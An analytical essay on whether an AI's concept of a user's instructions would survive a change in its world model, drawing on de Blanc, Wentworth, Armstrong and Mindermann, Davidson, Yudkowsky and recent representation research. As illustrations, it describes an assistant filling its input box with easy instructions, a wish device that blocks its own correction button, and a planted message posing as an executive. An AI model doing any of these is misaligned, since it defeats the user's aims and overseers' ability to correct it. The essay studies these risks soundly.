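Even if an assistant understands its user well today, it may later learn something that changes its basic picture of the world. Its concept of "the user wants this" might then match nothing, or the wrong thing. Step 3 holds only if the concept of intention is about as likely to fail in this way as concepts such as fairness.

### Carrying a goal into a new world model

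Suppose engineers build a machine to keep a room at a steady temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, it can no longer determine which states of the room satisfy its goal. This example is based on one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which also proposes a way to translate the goal into the new physics.

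His method assigns each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with probabilities as the shares. The new state then inherits a weighted average of the old values:

`value of new state s = sum, over old states t, of (share of s assigned to t) × (value of t)`

Suppose the assistant's old model allows only two possibilities: the user asked it to delete the reports, or she didn't. Deleting them is worth 10 if she asked and −10 if she didn't. The assistant then learns that a message can come from her account in several ways. With made-up shares, the translation might look like this:

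| State in the new model | Share assigned to "asked" | Share assigned to "didn't ask" | Value of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrote the message herself | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| A writing tool drafted it and she sent it unread | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| A program sent it without telling her | 0.3 | 0.7 | −4 |
| Nobody sent anything | 0 | 1 | −10 |

For the unread draft, the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, so the assistant would go ahead. If the shares were reversed, it would leave the reports alone.

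De Blanc chooses the shares so that each model can be used in place of the other to make predictions. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. A program searches for the mapping with the least total mismatch.

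The method fits instructions awkwardly because it compares states only by what they predict. The unread draft puts the same words on the screen as a message the user wrote and mostly leads to the same events, so the method would probably assign it almost entirely to "asked." That may be right, since people are responsible for what they send. But the method would also treat a good forgery that nobody noticed as asking, since it would look the same and have the same consequences.

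De Blanc's own test is more encouraging. An agent believes that a corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers a fifth square. The best mapping from ten runs of the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand on the right. The mapping split the new middle square, which had no clear counterpart, almost evenly between the two old inner squares, with shares of 0.503 and 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, its new goal would have covered two squares, with the second square worth 1 and the middle square about half as much.

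So one change of world model can leave one goal intact and blur another. The goal that survived was one the agent could check by looking. De Blanc's method applies the same procedure to "the user asked" and "the outcome is fair," but the two may not survive the change equally well. He also calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, so it is more useful for illustrating the problem than for predicting what a real assistant would do.

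Defining the goal by what the agent perceives avoids translation altogether, since the agent's senses stay the same when its theories change. For example, an assistant could aim to obey whatever text appears in the user's input box. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and perceptions are only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. An assistant with this aim would have a reason to fill the box with easy instructions of its own.

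### What the words of an instruction refer to

A system stores a budget as one file but displays it in two folders. A user who sees it in both thinks there are two files and tells the assistant, "Delete my copy of the budget, but keep the shared one." The assistant may understand exactly what she believes and wants, but there is no separate copy to delete.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses this kind of difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's goals mostly concern latent variables, things that people infer rather than directly observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In Wentworth's example, a person wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. It is hard to say what an AI should do for this person if there are no ghosts.

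The pointers problem is to work out what the variables in a person's model of the world correspond to, if anything, in the world itself or in another model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model may make bad predictions, because the model includes things that don't exist, such as ghosts. If the AI uses a better model instead, the person's goal may be undefined, because it may refer to things that the better model leaves out.

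The AI can't avoid this problem by aiming to make the person believe it succeeded. The user wanted the old reports gone, and hiding them would only make her think they were. Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, so the AI concludes that they prefer worlds where massacres are kept out of the news.

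He concludes that the difficult part is the pointing, not the values. This supports step 3 more than de Blanc's method does, because both aims share this difficulty. "Report," "old" and "Friday" belong to the speaker's world model just as "fairness" does, so a designer who switches from values to instructions still has to connect the speaker's words to the world.

But Wentworth also thinks many of these variables do correspond to something. "Tree" names a pattern found all over the Earth. An alien with a completely different world model could recognize it, because examining one tree tells you about others. Most nouns in everyday instructions probably name patterns like this. When one doesn't, as with the user's copy of the budget, the assistant can tell her there is only one file and ask what she would like to do.

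To have that conversation, the assistant needs to represent her as wanting something that doesn't exist. The concept of wanting still works here, even though the concept of a separate copy has failed. Step 3 is about the concept of wanting, which is also a latent variable. Nobody observes a want directly, so a system with a new world model would have to infer the concept again from what people do.

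### Three speakers who type the same thing

Suppose a user can type only "Delete" or "Keep" and always types "Delete." The natural conclusion is that she wants the reports gone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that her behavior fits very different explanations equally well. They describe a person by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those numbers into behavior. At least three combinations would produce this user's messages:

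| Speaker | Value of typing "Delete" | Value of typing "Keep" | How the speaker chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value | "Delete" |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value | "Delete" |
| Without goals | 0 | 0 | Types "Delete" whatever the values are | "Delete" |

More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking her won't help either, because an answer such as "Yes, I really want them gone" is more behavior, and it is consistent with all three descriptions.

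When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The behavior can be computed from any combination of planner and reward function that fits it, so no such combination can be much simpler than the behavior. Describing the speaker as having no goals takes only a program for the behavior and a few extra symbols. A realistic description must be much longer because it has to specify how people go wrong. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic description must include the size of each such effect.

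Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the program for a person's behavior takes 1,000 bits, a description of her without goals takes 1,010, and a realistic description takes 1,200. A standard way of favoring simplicity halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit. The realistic description therefore starts out 2^190 times less likely than the one without goals. Reversing the realistic description, so that she hates everything she seems to like and always chooses badly, might take only two more bits. The reversed description would then start out only four times less likely than the realistic one, and no evidence from her behavior could widen that gap.

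Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd descriptions are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that every realistic description is much more complex, and their argument is informal and rests partly on how much people disagree about what counts as rational.

So an assistant that had to rebuild its understanding of people after an ontological shift could know everything about their behavior, prefer simple theories, and still not work out what they want. This is as true of a passing wish to have some reports deleted as it is of a lasting concern for one's children. This conclusion is close to the parity claim in step 3.

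Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share "normative assumptions", which nobody can deduce from observation alone. Designers could build some of these assumptions into an AI system. Human writing contains countless judgments about what people want, and the designers of a language model trained on it could add the assumption that most of those judgments are correct.

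Interpreting instructions may also take fewer or weaker assumptions than learning values, although the same gap in the evidence affects both. To interpret "Delete," an assistant might need to assume only that people usually want what they ask for. To learn the values of a smoker who keeps failing to quit, it would have to decide which part of her behavior is the mistake. If she says "Don't order me any cigarettes this week," it can follow the instruction without deciding that.

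An observer could also try to infer what a person wants from how she reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. An observer who could see whether her decision procedure used the cards or Bob's behavior could tell which she wanted. But the observer would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that is the pointers problem again.

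### Predicting people without mentioning wants

A sufficiently powerful system could predict from the state of a user's nerves and muscles that she is about to type "Clear out the old reports." It might never need the idea that she wants them gone.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, raises this possibility in *The Artificial Intentional Stance*. He distinguishes an AI's best-predicting model of the world from a model that contains people who want things. Designers need the AI to have the second model, but training it to predict as well as possible pushes it toward the first. Also rewarding it for predicting efficiently might not fix this. People may talk about wants because doing so is an efficient way to predict each other, but their theories of psychology have changed over history. An AI could therefore settle on an efficient theory that no human would recognize.

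Designers also can't simply add a rule that certain objects are people with wants. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner explains that "abstraction is contagious." To represent that he wants to go to the gym, an AI also needs human-scale concepts of going and of a gym, because he doesn't want any particular arrangement of particles. He compares this to a tick, whose world consists largely of things to climb and mammals it detects by smell and warmth. It would be hard to describe what a tick is after without those categories. By the same reasoning, an assistant could become unable to represent "she wants the reports gone" by losing the concept of a report.

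The philosopher Paul Churchland went much further in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981). He argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and probably a false one, because it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemistry replaced phlogiston. He rejected the defense that a desire is just whatever state plays a certain role in producing behavior, which would mean neuroscience could only discover what desires are made of. He answered that chemists could have saved phlogiston the same way, by defining it as whatever plays a certain role in burning.

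If he was right, a system with a better world model than ours would have no more use for a user's intentions than a chemist has for phlogiston. The best-known reply is Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991). Dennett had long distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains that one can work from its physical makeup, assume that it will behave as its designer meant it to, or take the "intentional stance" and predict that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Dennett compared the intentions we attribute to people with centers of gravity, which, as *The stance scanned* (2015) notes, help us predict how things will behave but are not extra physical objects.

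In "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real in the same way as patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on. Five cells in a certain arrangement, called a glider, reproduce their shape one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 squares away, if nothing gets in its way. The rules of the game mention only cells, but the glider is a real pattern because anyone who ignores it has to calculate every cell 400 times to make the same prediction. Similarly, if we know that a user wants the reports gone by Friday, we can predict a good deal about what she will type, open and complain about this week. A description of her neurons that let us predict as much would be enormous.

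Dennett's reply is persuasive against Churchland's claim that there may be nothing to find. Everyday psychology doesn't have to explain sleep to predict who will come to a meeting. But the reply only partly answers Steiner, who denies that training for prediction will lead an AI to describe people in terms of the pattern Dennett points to, even if that pattern exists. An AI with limited computing power has a strong reason to use shortcuts, and attributing wants to people is a very good one. But Dennett allowed that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person's behavior, each with its own errors, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. An AI could therefore use a shortcut of its own that disagreed with ours about some instructions.

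Steiner concludes that the AI will need information from people about how they understand each other. Current language models get a great deal of it from the human writing they are trained on. An assistant is therefore less likely to start without the concept of wanting, though a much more capable successor might still stop using it.

Churchland's scenario would undermine human values as much as intentions, at least if designers define values as what people care about, because caring is the same sort of state as wanting. An AI that found no wants in the world would find nothing that people cared about either. This shows that values would fail whenever intentions did, but step 3 needs the converse, that intentions would fail whenever values did. An AI might lose the concept of dignity in a shift and still be able to tell that someone wants a cup of tea. To rule this out, one has to show that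 understanding what a speaker intends depends on understanding what is worth wanting.

### Charity toward the speaker

Donald Davidson's work on interpretation gives a reason to think that it does. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of an unknown language. Suppose the speaker says the same sentence whenever it rains. The interpreter can take it to mean "It's raining" only by assuming that the speaker can tell when it's raining. If she might be wrong about the weather every time, the sentence could mean anything. What a person says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, so the interpreter has to make assumptions about one to work out the other. Davidson's principle of charity is to assume that speakers are mostly right and reasonable by the interpreter's own standards.

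Davidson applied the principle of charity to desires as well. In "Mental Events" (1970), he wrote that we try to find the other person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good." This supplies the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing. Charity rules out the anti-rational speaker, who types "Delete" because she wants the reports kept. Nobody could make sense of a person who always acted against her own aims. But the interpreter must then use some idea of what is good. Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Clear out the old reports, the auditors are coming." She may want a tidy folder, or she may want to destroy evidence. An assistant that followed Davidson would lean toward the first reading partly because tidying up is the more decent aim.

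If all interpretation works like this, an AI whose concepts of good and bad had collapsed could no longer tell what anyone intended. Step 3 requires interpretation to depend on those concepts in this way.

The usual reply is that charity requires too much agreement. Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that an interpreter should instead assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world in much the same way as the interpreter's own. On this principle, we can attribute a foolish belief or a wicked desire to someone if we can see how a person in that position would come to have it. A historian can explain a medieval inquisitor's aims without sharing them. Likewise, if the user has just asked how long auditors usually keep copies, the assistant could conclude that she means to destroy evidence.

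Grandy's version weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it. The interpreter no longer has to consider the speaker's aims good, but still needs to know what kinds of things people find worth having, such as money, safety or revenge. That is knowledge about human values, though rough knowledge may be enough. Charity also applies to interpreting a whole person, and it tolerates many local mistakes. An AI that lost the concept of dignity would misread some requests at a funeral, but it could still understand nearly every request in a kitchen.

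### Wishes and their unstated conditions

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the most forceful argument that recognizing an instruction depends on attributing intentions. Yudkowsky imagines that your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a time machine to reset time until a specified outcome occurs. The device can't interpret English, so you point it at a photograph of your mother and set it to favor outcomes in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast meets that specification by throwing her body high into the air.

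You can also press a button if you regret your wish, and the device makes outcomes in which you press it extremely unlikely. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls on you. The device has prevented the correction without improving the outcome.

Yudkowsky argues that no list of exceptions would fix the wish. If you forbid explosions, your mother may fall from a window. You also care whether she is burned, whether the rescue leaves her traumatized, and whether a stranger or the family dog dies to save her. You wouldn't think to mention most of these concerns, because a human rescuer would never consider the plans they rule out. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." If the same is true of instructions, following one as the speaker means it requires all of human values, and any shift that damaged those values would make the instruction unsafe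 too.

The danger of a wish also depends on how far the device shifts the probabilities. Suppose that without the device, your mother has an 89 percent chance of staying inside, a 10 percent chance of being carried out by a firefighter, a 0.9 percent chance of falling from a window and a 0.1 percent chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. If you ask only that she end up outside, the device rules out the first possibility and keeps the others in the same proportions. The firefighter's chance rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent, and the explosion's to about 1 percent. If you ask that she be 100 meters away within five seconds, an explosion is almost the only way. Carlsmith makes a similar point when he contrasts an AI that rejects unacceptable actions with one that searches for an extreme.

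So a modest wish can be fairly safe without an entire morality behind it, as long as it could come true through ordinary events. This helps with clearing out reports, which people do harmlessly every day. It helps much less with a task that nobody has managed before, because the AI has no normal method to fall back on.

The Outcome Pump also understands nothing, whereas a capable AI would know that you want your mother alive. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying he had never meant to deny this. His point was about how much an AI's goals have to include, and he said it was no evidence that a superintelligence couldn't understand or predict human values. A defender of instruction-following can accept the point and answer that the AI only has to want to do what its principal means, and can work out the rest from its understanding of people.

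This answer assumes that the AI's aim stays linked to its understanding of people. After an ontological shift, an AI would have good reason to rebuild that understanding, since it needs to predict people, but no such reason to reconnect its aim to the rebuilt version. If its aim still pointed to the old concept of "what the user means," the AI could understand the user better than ever and no longer be trying to do what she asked. An AI that aimed at human values would face the same risk, although it might have hundreds of links to maintain if those values were specified separately, while the instruction-follower has only one.

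Some instructions depend far more on morality than an order to fetch coffee does. In a comment on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, a reader asked Herd whether people could tell a superintelligent instruction-follower to act on its own and do the right thing. Herd agreed that instruction-following extends that far in principle, but said the question would then be how the AI understood "the right thing." For that instruction, step 3 is true almost by definition, because the AI can't know what the speaker means without knowing what is right.

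## Which parts of the concept would survive a changed world model

The parts of the concept of an instruction depend on different things and could fail separately, although step 3 of the argument about AI treats the concept as a single thing that survives or fails. After an ontological shift, an assistant might still know that the user has typed "Clear out the old reports before Friday" and wants something gone, but have nothing in its world model that counts as a report. Or it might still understand what reports are but no longer know whose orders to follow.

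Many changes of belief threaten no part of the concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on AI world models, calls it an ontic shift when an agent starts or stops believing in one particular thing. For example, if the assistant discovers that the March report doesn't exist, it can carry on with the others. If it instead comes to think that there are no documents, only data that programs assemble into pages on request, the shift is ontological, and the assistant has to work out what the user's words now require.

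### Five parts of an instruction

| Part | What it needs from the world model | What would undo it | Whether asking the user helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A way to tell which input comes from the user | A new interface or message format | Yes, while one channel still works |
| Sentence meaning | The vocabulary and grammar of the user's language | Losing track of how people use the words | Usually, because the user can rephrase |
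| Reference | Things that match the words, such as files and dates | Things that merge, split or turn out not to exist | Yes, if the assistant notices the mismatch |
| Intention | The idea that people want things | A way of predicting people that leaves out wants | Only partly, because the assistant has to interpret the answer |
| Authority | Persons, roles and the rules that connect them | Rules that lapse, or persons who no longer stay single | Only if somebody has undisputed authority to settle it |

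New physics would not affect the signal, since the text would still arrive in the same box. Sentence meaning is also fairly safe, because the assistant can keep it as a fact about how people talk. For example, a modern chemist can explain what "Keep the phlogiston inside the jar" meant without believing in phlogiston.

Reference is more vulnerable to such a change, and its failures can be hard to notice. On many computers, deleting a file only removes its entry from an index, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. An assistant that learned this might conclude that "delete" had always meant overwriting. If it then asked, "Shall I delete the reports?", the user would say yes, and neither would realize that they meant different things. It would do better to ask, "Nobody will be able to recover these reports. Is that what you want?" The user can answer that without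 knowing about the assistant's new categories.

Questioning an assistant about its plans gets harder as its world model and the user's grow apart. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that asking people what they believe exists works only if they are honest, have a language and share our categories at least roughly. Questioning an assistant relies on the same conditions, and a severe shift in its world model removes the shared categories.

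Asking users what they want helps least when an assistant has lost the concept of intention, because it has to interpret their answers too. An assistant that no longer attributed wants to anyone might learn that users usually complain less after saying "Yes, go ahead," but it couldn't take the words as telling it what the user wants. A partial failure is easier to repair. If the assistant misjudges what people want from a long project but still understands a plain yes or no, it can ask yes-or-no questions about small parts of the project.

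### Who may give the order

The concept of authority is in some ways like the concept of a pawn in chess, which *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives as an example of a concept people invent for a purpose. Nothing about the wood makes a piece a pawn, so a new theory of wood wouldn't change which pieces are pawns. Similarly, a new theory of matter wouldn't change who runs the records office. But a mind with no interest in chess would have no reason to invent the concept of a pawn, and an AI might learn about offices only as far as it needed to predict who obeys whom.

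Suppose the assistant's rule is to do what Nora, the head of records, tells it. If it obeys a message forged in her name, it is mistaken about who sent the message, but nothing is wrong with its concept of authority. A digital signature or a phone call could correct the mistake.

Now suppose Nora shares the job with Omar and Priya, and the rule is to do what most of them want. Nora's order of preference for the reports is delete, archive, keep. Omar's is archive, keep, delete, and Priya's is keep, delete, archive. Two of the three prefer deleting to archiving, two prefer archiving to keeping, and two prefer keeping to deleting. Even if the assistant knew all three minds perfectly, it would find no option that beats both of the others. A better world model wouldn't resolve this, because the colleagues haven't decided what to do when the majority rule gives no winner. They have to choose a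 procedure for that, such as giving Nora the final say.

If Nora retires, the company's rules may name a successor, and the assistant can look up who it is. If they don't, somebody has to appoint one. Asking Nora settles the matter only if she has the right to choose.

Nora may also use an AI agent to handle her correspondence, and the agent may tell the assistant to clear out the reports when she hasn't thought about them. It's debatable whether the agent intends anything, but the assistant can leave that question open. The assistant needs to know how much Nora has delegated. If she told the agent to run the archive, the assistant can check that, but if she never considered whether the agent could order deletions, she still has to decide whether it can.

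Copying a mind would cause a different problem. Suppose a future technology produces two people who both remember being Nora and hiring the assistant. One tells it to delete the reports, and the other tells it to keep them. If the assistant asks which of them is Nora, both sincerely answer "I am." Some philosophers would say that Nora is the one with the original body. If they are wrong, there may be no fact that settles the question. The concept would then fail, because it assumes that only one person at a time can be Nora. People could adopt a new rule, such as requiring both to agree, but the assistant couldn't get this rule by asking Nora.

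Only the copied mind involves a change in basic categories. Forgery, disagreement, succession and delegation would be problems even for an assistant whose world model never changed, so they make instruction-following harder but don't support step 3. An AI that served human values would also have to decide how to treat the two Noras, for instance whether to count their interests once or twice.

### Values depend on intentions too

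Much of what people value involves what they or others want. Taking a bicycle is theft only if the owner hasn't agreed. People distinguish a cruel remark from a clumsy one by what the speaker was trying to do, and they care about keeping promises, which nobody can make or accept without some grasp of intentions. Losing the concept of intention would therefore damage human values as well as instruction-following, while losing a concept such as dignity could leave ordinary requests understandable. This inclusion argument implies that instruction-following is at least as likely as human values to survive a changed world model, and probably more likely.

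The argument is stronger for intention than for authority. A person can value consent without knowing whose orders a particular assistant should follow, so following instructions requires at least some knowledge that human values might not include. The argument also depends on an AI being able to understand ordinary wants without knowing much about what is worth wanting. Davidson's principle of charity gives some reason to doubt this.

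Suppose, purely for illustration, that instruction-following needs three concepts, that human values need those three and 17 others, and that each concept has a 0.95 chance of surviving a shift. If the concepts survive or fail independently, the chance that all of them survive is 0.95³, or about 0.86, for instruction-following and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, for human values.

The concepts may not be independent, because many of them could rely on a single concept of mind. Suppose that concept has a 0.96 chance of surviving, and that if it survives, each of the 20 has a 0.99 chance. If it fails, they all fail. Each concept's overall chance is still about 0.95, but the chances of keeping a whole set are now much closer:

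| How the concepts fail | All three survive | All 20 survive |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Mostly through a shared concept of mind | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Only through a shared concept of mind | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A larger set of concepts can't be more likely to survive whole than a smaller set it contains. But if nearly all the risk comes from losing the concept of mind, the two aims are about equally fragile, as stated in step 3. The disagreement is partly about whether a change is more likely to remove concepts from the world model one at a time or to remove minds from it altogether.

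### Gradual failure

A defender of human values can object that losing one concept in 20 counts as total failure in these figures. An AI that had lost only its concept of beauty might still be kind, honest and fair. Suppose people could live with an AI that had lost any two of the 20. If failures are independent, the chance of losing no more than two is about 0.92, compared with a 0.86 chance that instruction-following keeps all three of its concepts. On this view, human values fail gradually, while losing any one of its three concepts is enough to break instruction-following. For example, an assistant that has lost the concept of authority may obey whoever types next, even if it understands them well.

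How much this matters depends on how the AI uses the values it has left. By Carlsmith's reasoning, a missing value could ruin the result if the AI pushes the others to an extreme, but would do less harm if the AI only uses them to reject bad options. Designers can also guard one point of failure more closely than they can guard 20. They could regularly test whether the assistant still recognizes its principal, and give people an off switch that works even if the assistant understands nothing.

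### When one mind's concept must appear in another's

Some concepts may be so useful that almost any mind would have them, though the invented odds treat a concept's survival as luck. Wentworth suggested that "tree" is one of these concepts, as discussed in the previous section. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions that guarantee this kind of agreement between minds.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variables must account for everything that connects the two parts. Alice wants to know whether anyone who had Bob's variables could work out hers. This is certain if hers meets two conditions, which the temperature of a gas in a sealed container illustrates:

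- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine the variable. One chunk of the gas reveals the temperature as well as another chunk does.
- Mediation: once the variable is known, one part says nothing more about the other. Given the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help to predict the details of a distant one.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Each chunk alone reveals the temperature, so the chunks share that information. Bob's variables account for everything the chunks share, so they must contain the temperature too. Wentworth and Lorell also show that weaker conditions would not be enough. Bob could use the complete state of one chunk as his hidden variable, so Alice can be certain that his variable contains hers only if a single chunk reveals hers.

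The result also holds approximately. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. The medians of the two batches nearly always match, and knowing the coin's bias leaves only about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds.

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorem to intention or authority, but we can try. Let the two parts of the world be what the user types on Monday and how she reacts on Thursday, and let the variable be whether she wants the reports gone. Suppose either piece of evidence alone leaves a 10 percent chance of error, or about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The theorem limits how uncertain Bob's variables could leave the answer by adding the uncertainty from both pieces. Here the limit is 0.94 bits, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. If each piece left only a 1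 percent chance of error, the limit would be 0.16 bits. Even that assumes that only what she wants connects Monday's message with Thursday's reaction, but her mood and her beliefs about the backup probably connect them too.

By this test, a lifelong concern for one's children does better than a passing wish about some files, because it affects far more of what a person does. This counts somewhat against the view that short-term intentions are the more robust target. But a model could lose track of one user's wish and still keep the concept of wanting, which helps predict what nearly everyone does.

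The theorem also guarantees only that the information carries over. The speaker who wants the reports gone and the anti-rational speaker who hates what she asks for would type the same thing, so a variable that distinguished "Delete" from "Keep" would fit both. Bob could have that variable and still be wrong about which outcome would please her. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and that speakers still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

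### Do trained models arrive at the same concepts?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that AI models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten others that each model represented as most similar, then measured how much the vision model's list overlapped with the language model's. The overlap was greater for better language models.

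Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike by chance. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled pairs. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure of the models' overall arrangement of the items, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbors. They concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

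In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the first car's caption with one about the same make. The models still agreed about broad categories.

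Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict because their tests differ in strength. Ten neighbors out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the drop. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend in the overall arrangement, so whether that trend exists remains open. But in Koepke and colleagues' large collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed much better aligned than mixed pairs, so vision and language models probably differ in the details.

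Even close agreement might not mean that two models represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that similar representations can reflect a chance correlation. The models also learn from overlapping data, so their agreement is weak evidence about a future system that revises what it learned from people. These comparisons use pictures, video and sound with matching text, so none of them tests how models represent intention or authority.

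Research on abstract words is more relevant. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into types, such as physical experiences, emotions and word associations, and compared the mix for each noun with people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models' answers resembled one another's more than they resembled people's, and they mentioned emotions and other internal states less often than people did. The models did much better at rating how strongly a word related to emotion, thought and similar dimensions, where the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. This suggests that models can judge the mental side of these words better than their lists show.

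People's concepts don't match exactly either. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, had 125 people define nine everyday concepts and measured how similar the definitions were. People agreed about "plant" no more than about "game," although nature might seem to fix what a plant is. They can still understand each other when one asks another to water the plants. An assistant's concept of wanting may likewise only need to give the right answer in most situations it meets.

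Some evidence suggests that people in different cultures share the concept of intention even when their judgments seem to ignore it. In Madagascar, people expect incest to bring disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people there understand the difference between deliberate and accidental wrongs, including in cases of incest, but also worry about something other than blame. All these people have human brains, however, so their agreement doesn't show that an AI would form the same concept.

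The most direct evidence about authority comes from a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave it pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. In some prompts, one instruction came from the system message and the other from the user. In others, both were in the user's message, but one was attributed to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one was said to have the support of most professionals. Zeng then looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that predicted which instruction it would follow. The patterns for social standing resembled one another but were nearly unrelated to the pattern for system and user messages.

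So this model seems to have had at least two separate ways of determining whose instructions to follow. A change that damaged its representation of the official ranking might not affect its tendency to obey chief executives. A planted message written as if from a chief executive would then be especially dangerous.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In 2024 Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected human and AI concepts to differ more when they were about actions, and most when they were what he called reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. His example was "easy to understand", since what people find easy depends on how their minds work, and an AI that never experienced effort might have no such concept. He considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

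The concept of intention may also be reflective, since people understand what others want partly by imagining what they would want in the same position. If so, Yudkowsky's doubt applies to both design aims. An AI might predict a user's behavior extremely well using concepts that divide up her mental life in ways no human would recognize.

Wentworth replied that an AI might still need the concept of what humans find easy in order to predict them. The AI would apply the concept to people but not use it to guide its own thinking. It could treat the concept of wanting the same way, much as a doctor who has never had a migraine can learn to recognize one in a patient.

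Yudkowsky has a separate doubt that this reply doesn't address. Even if an AI has a concept that matches ours, he questions whether training can reliably make the AI aim at it.
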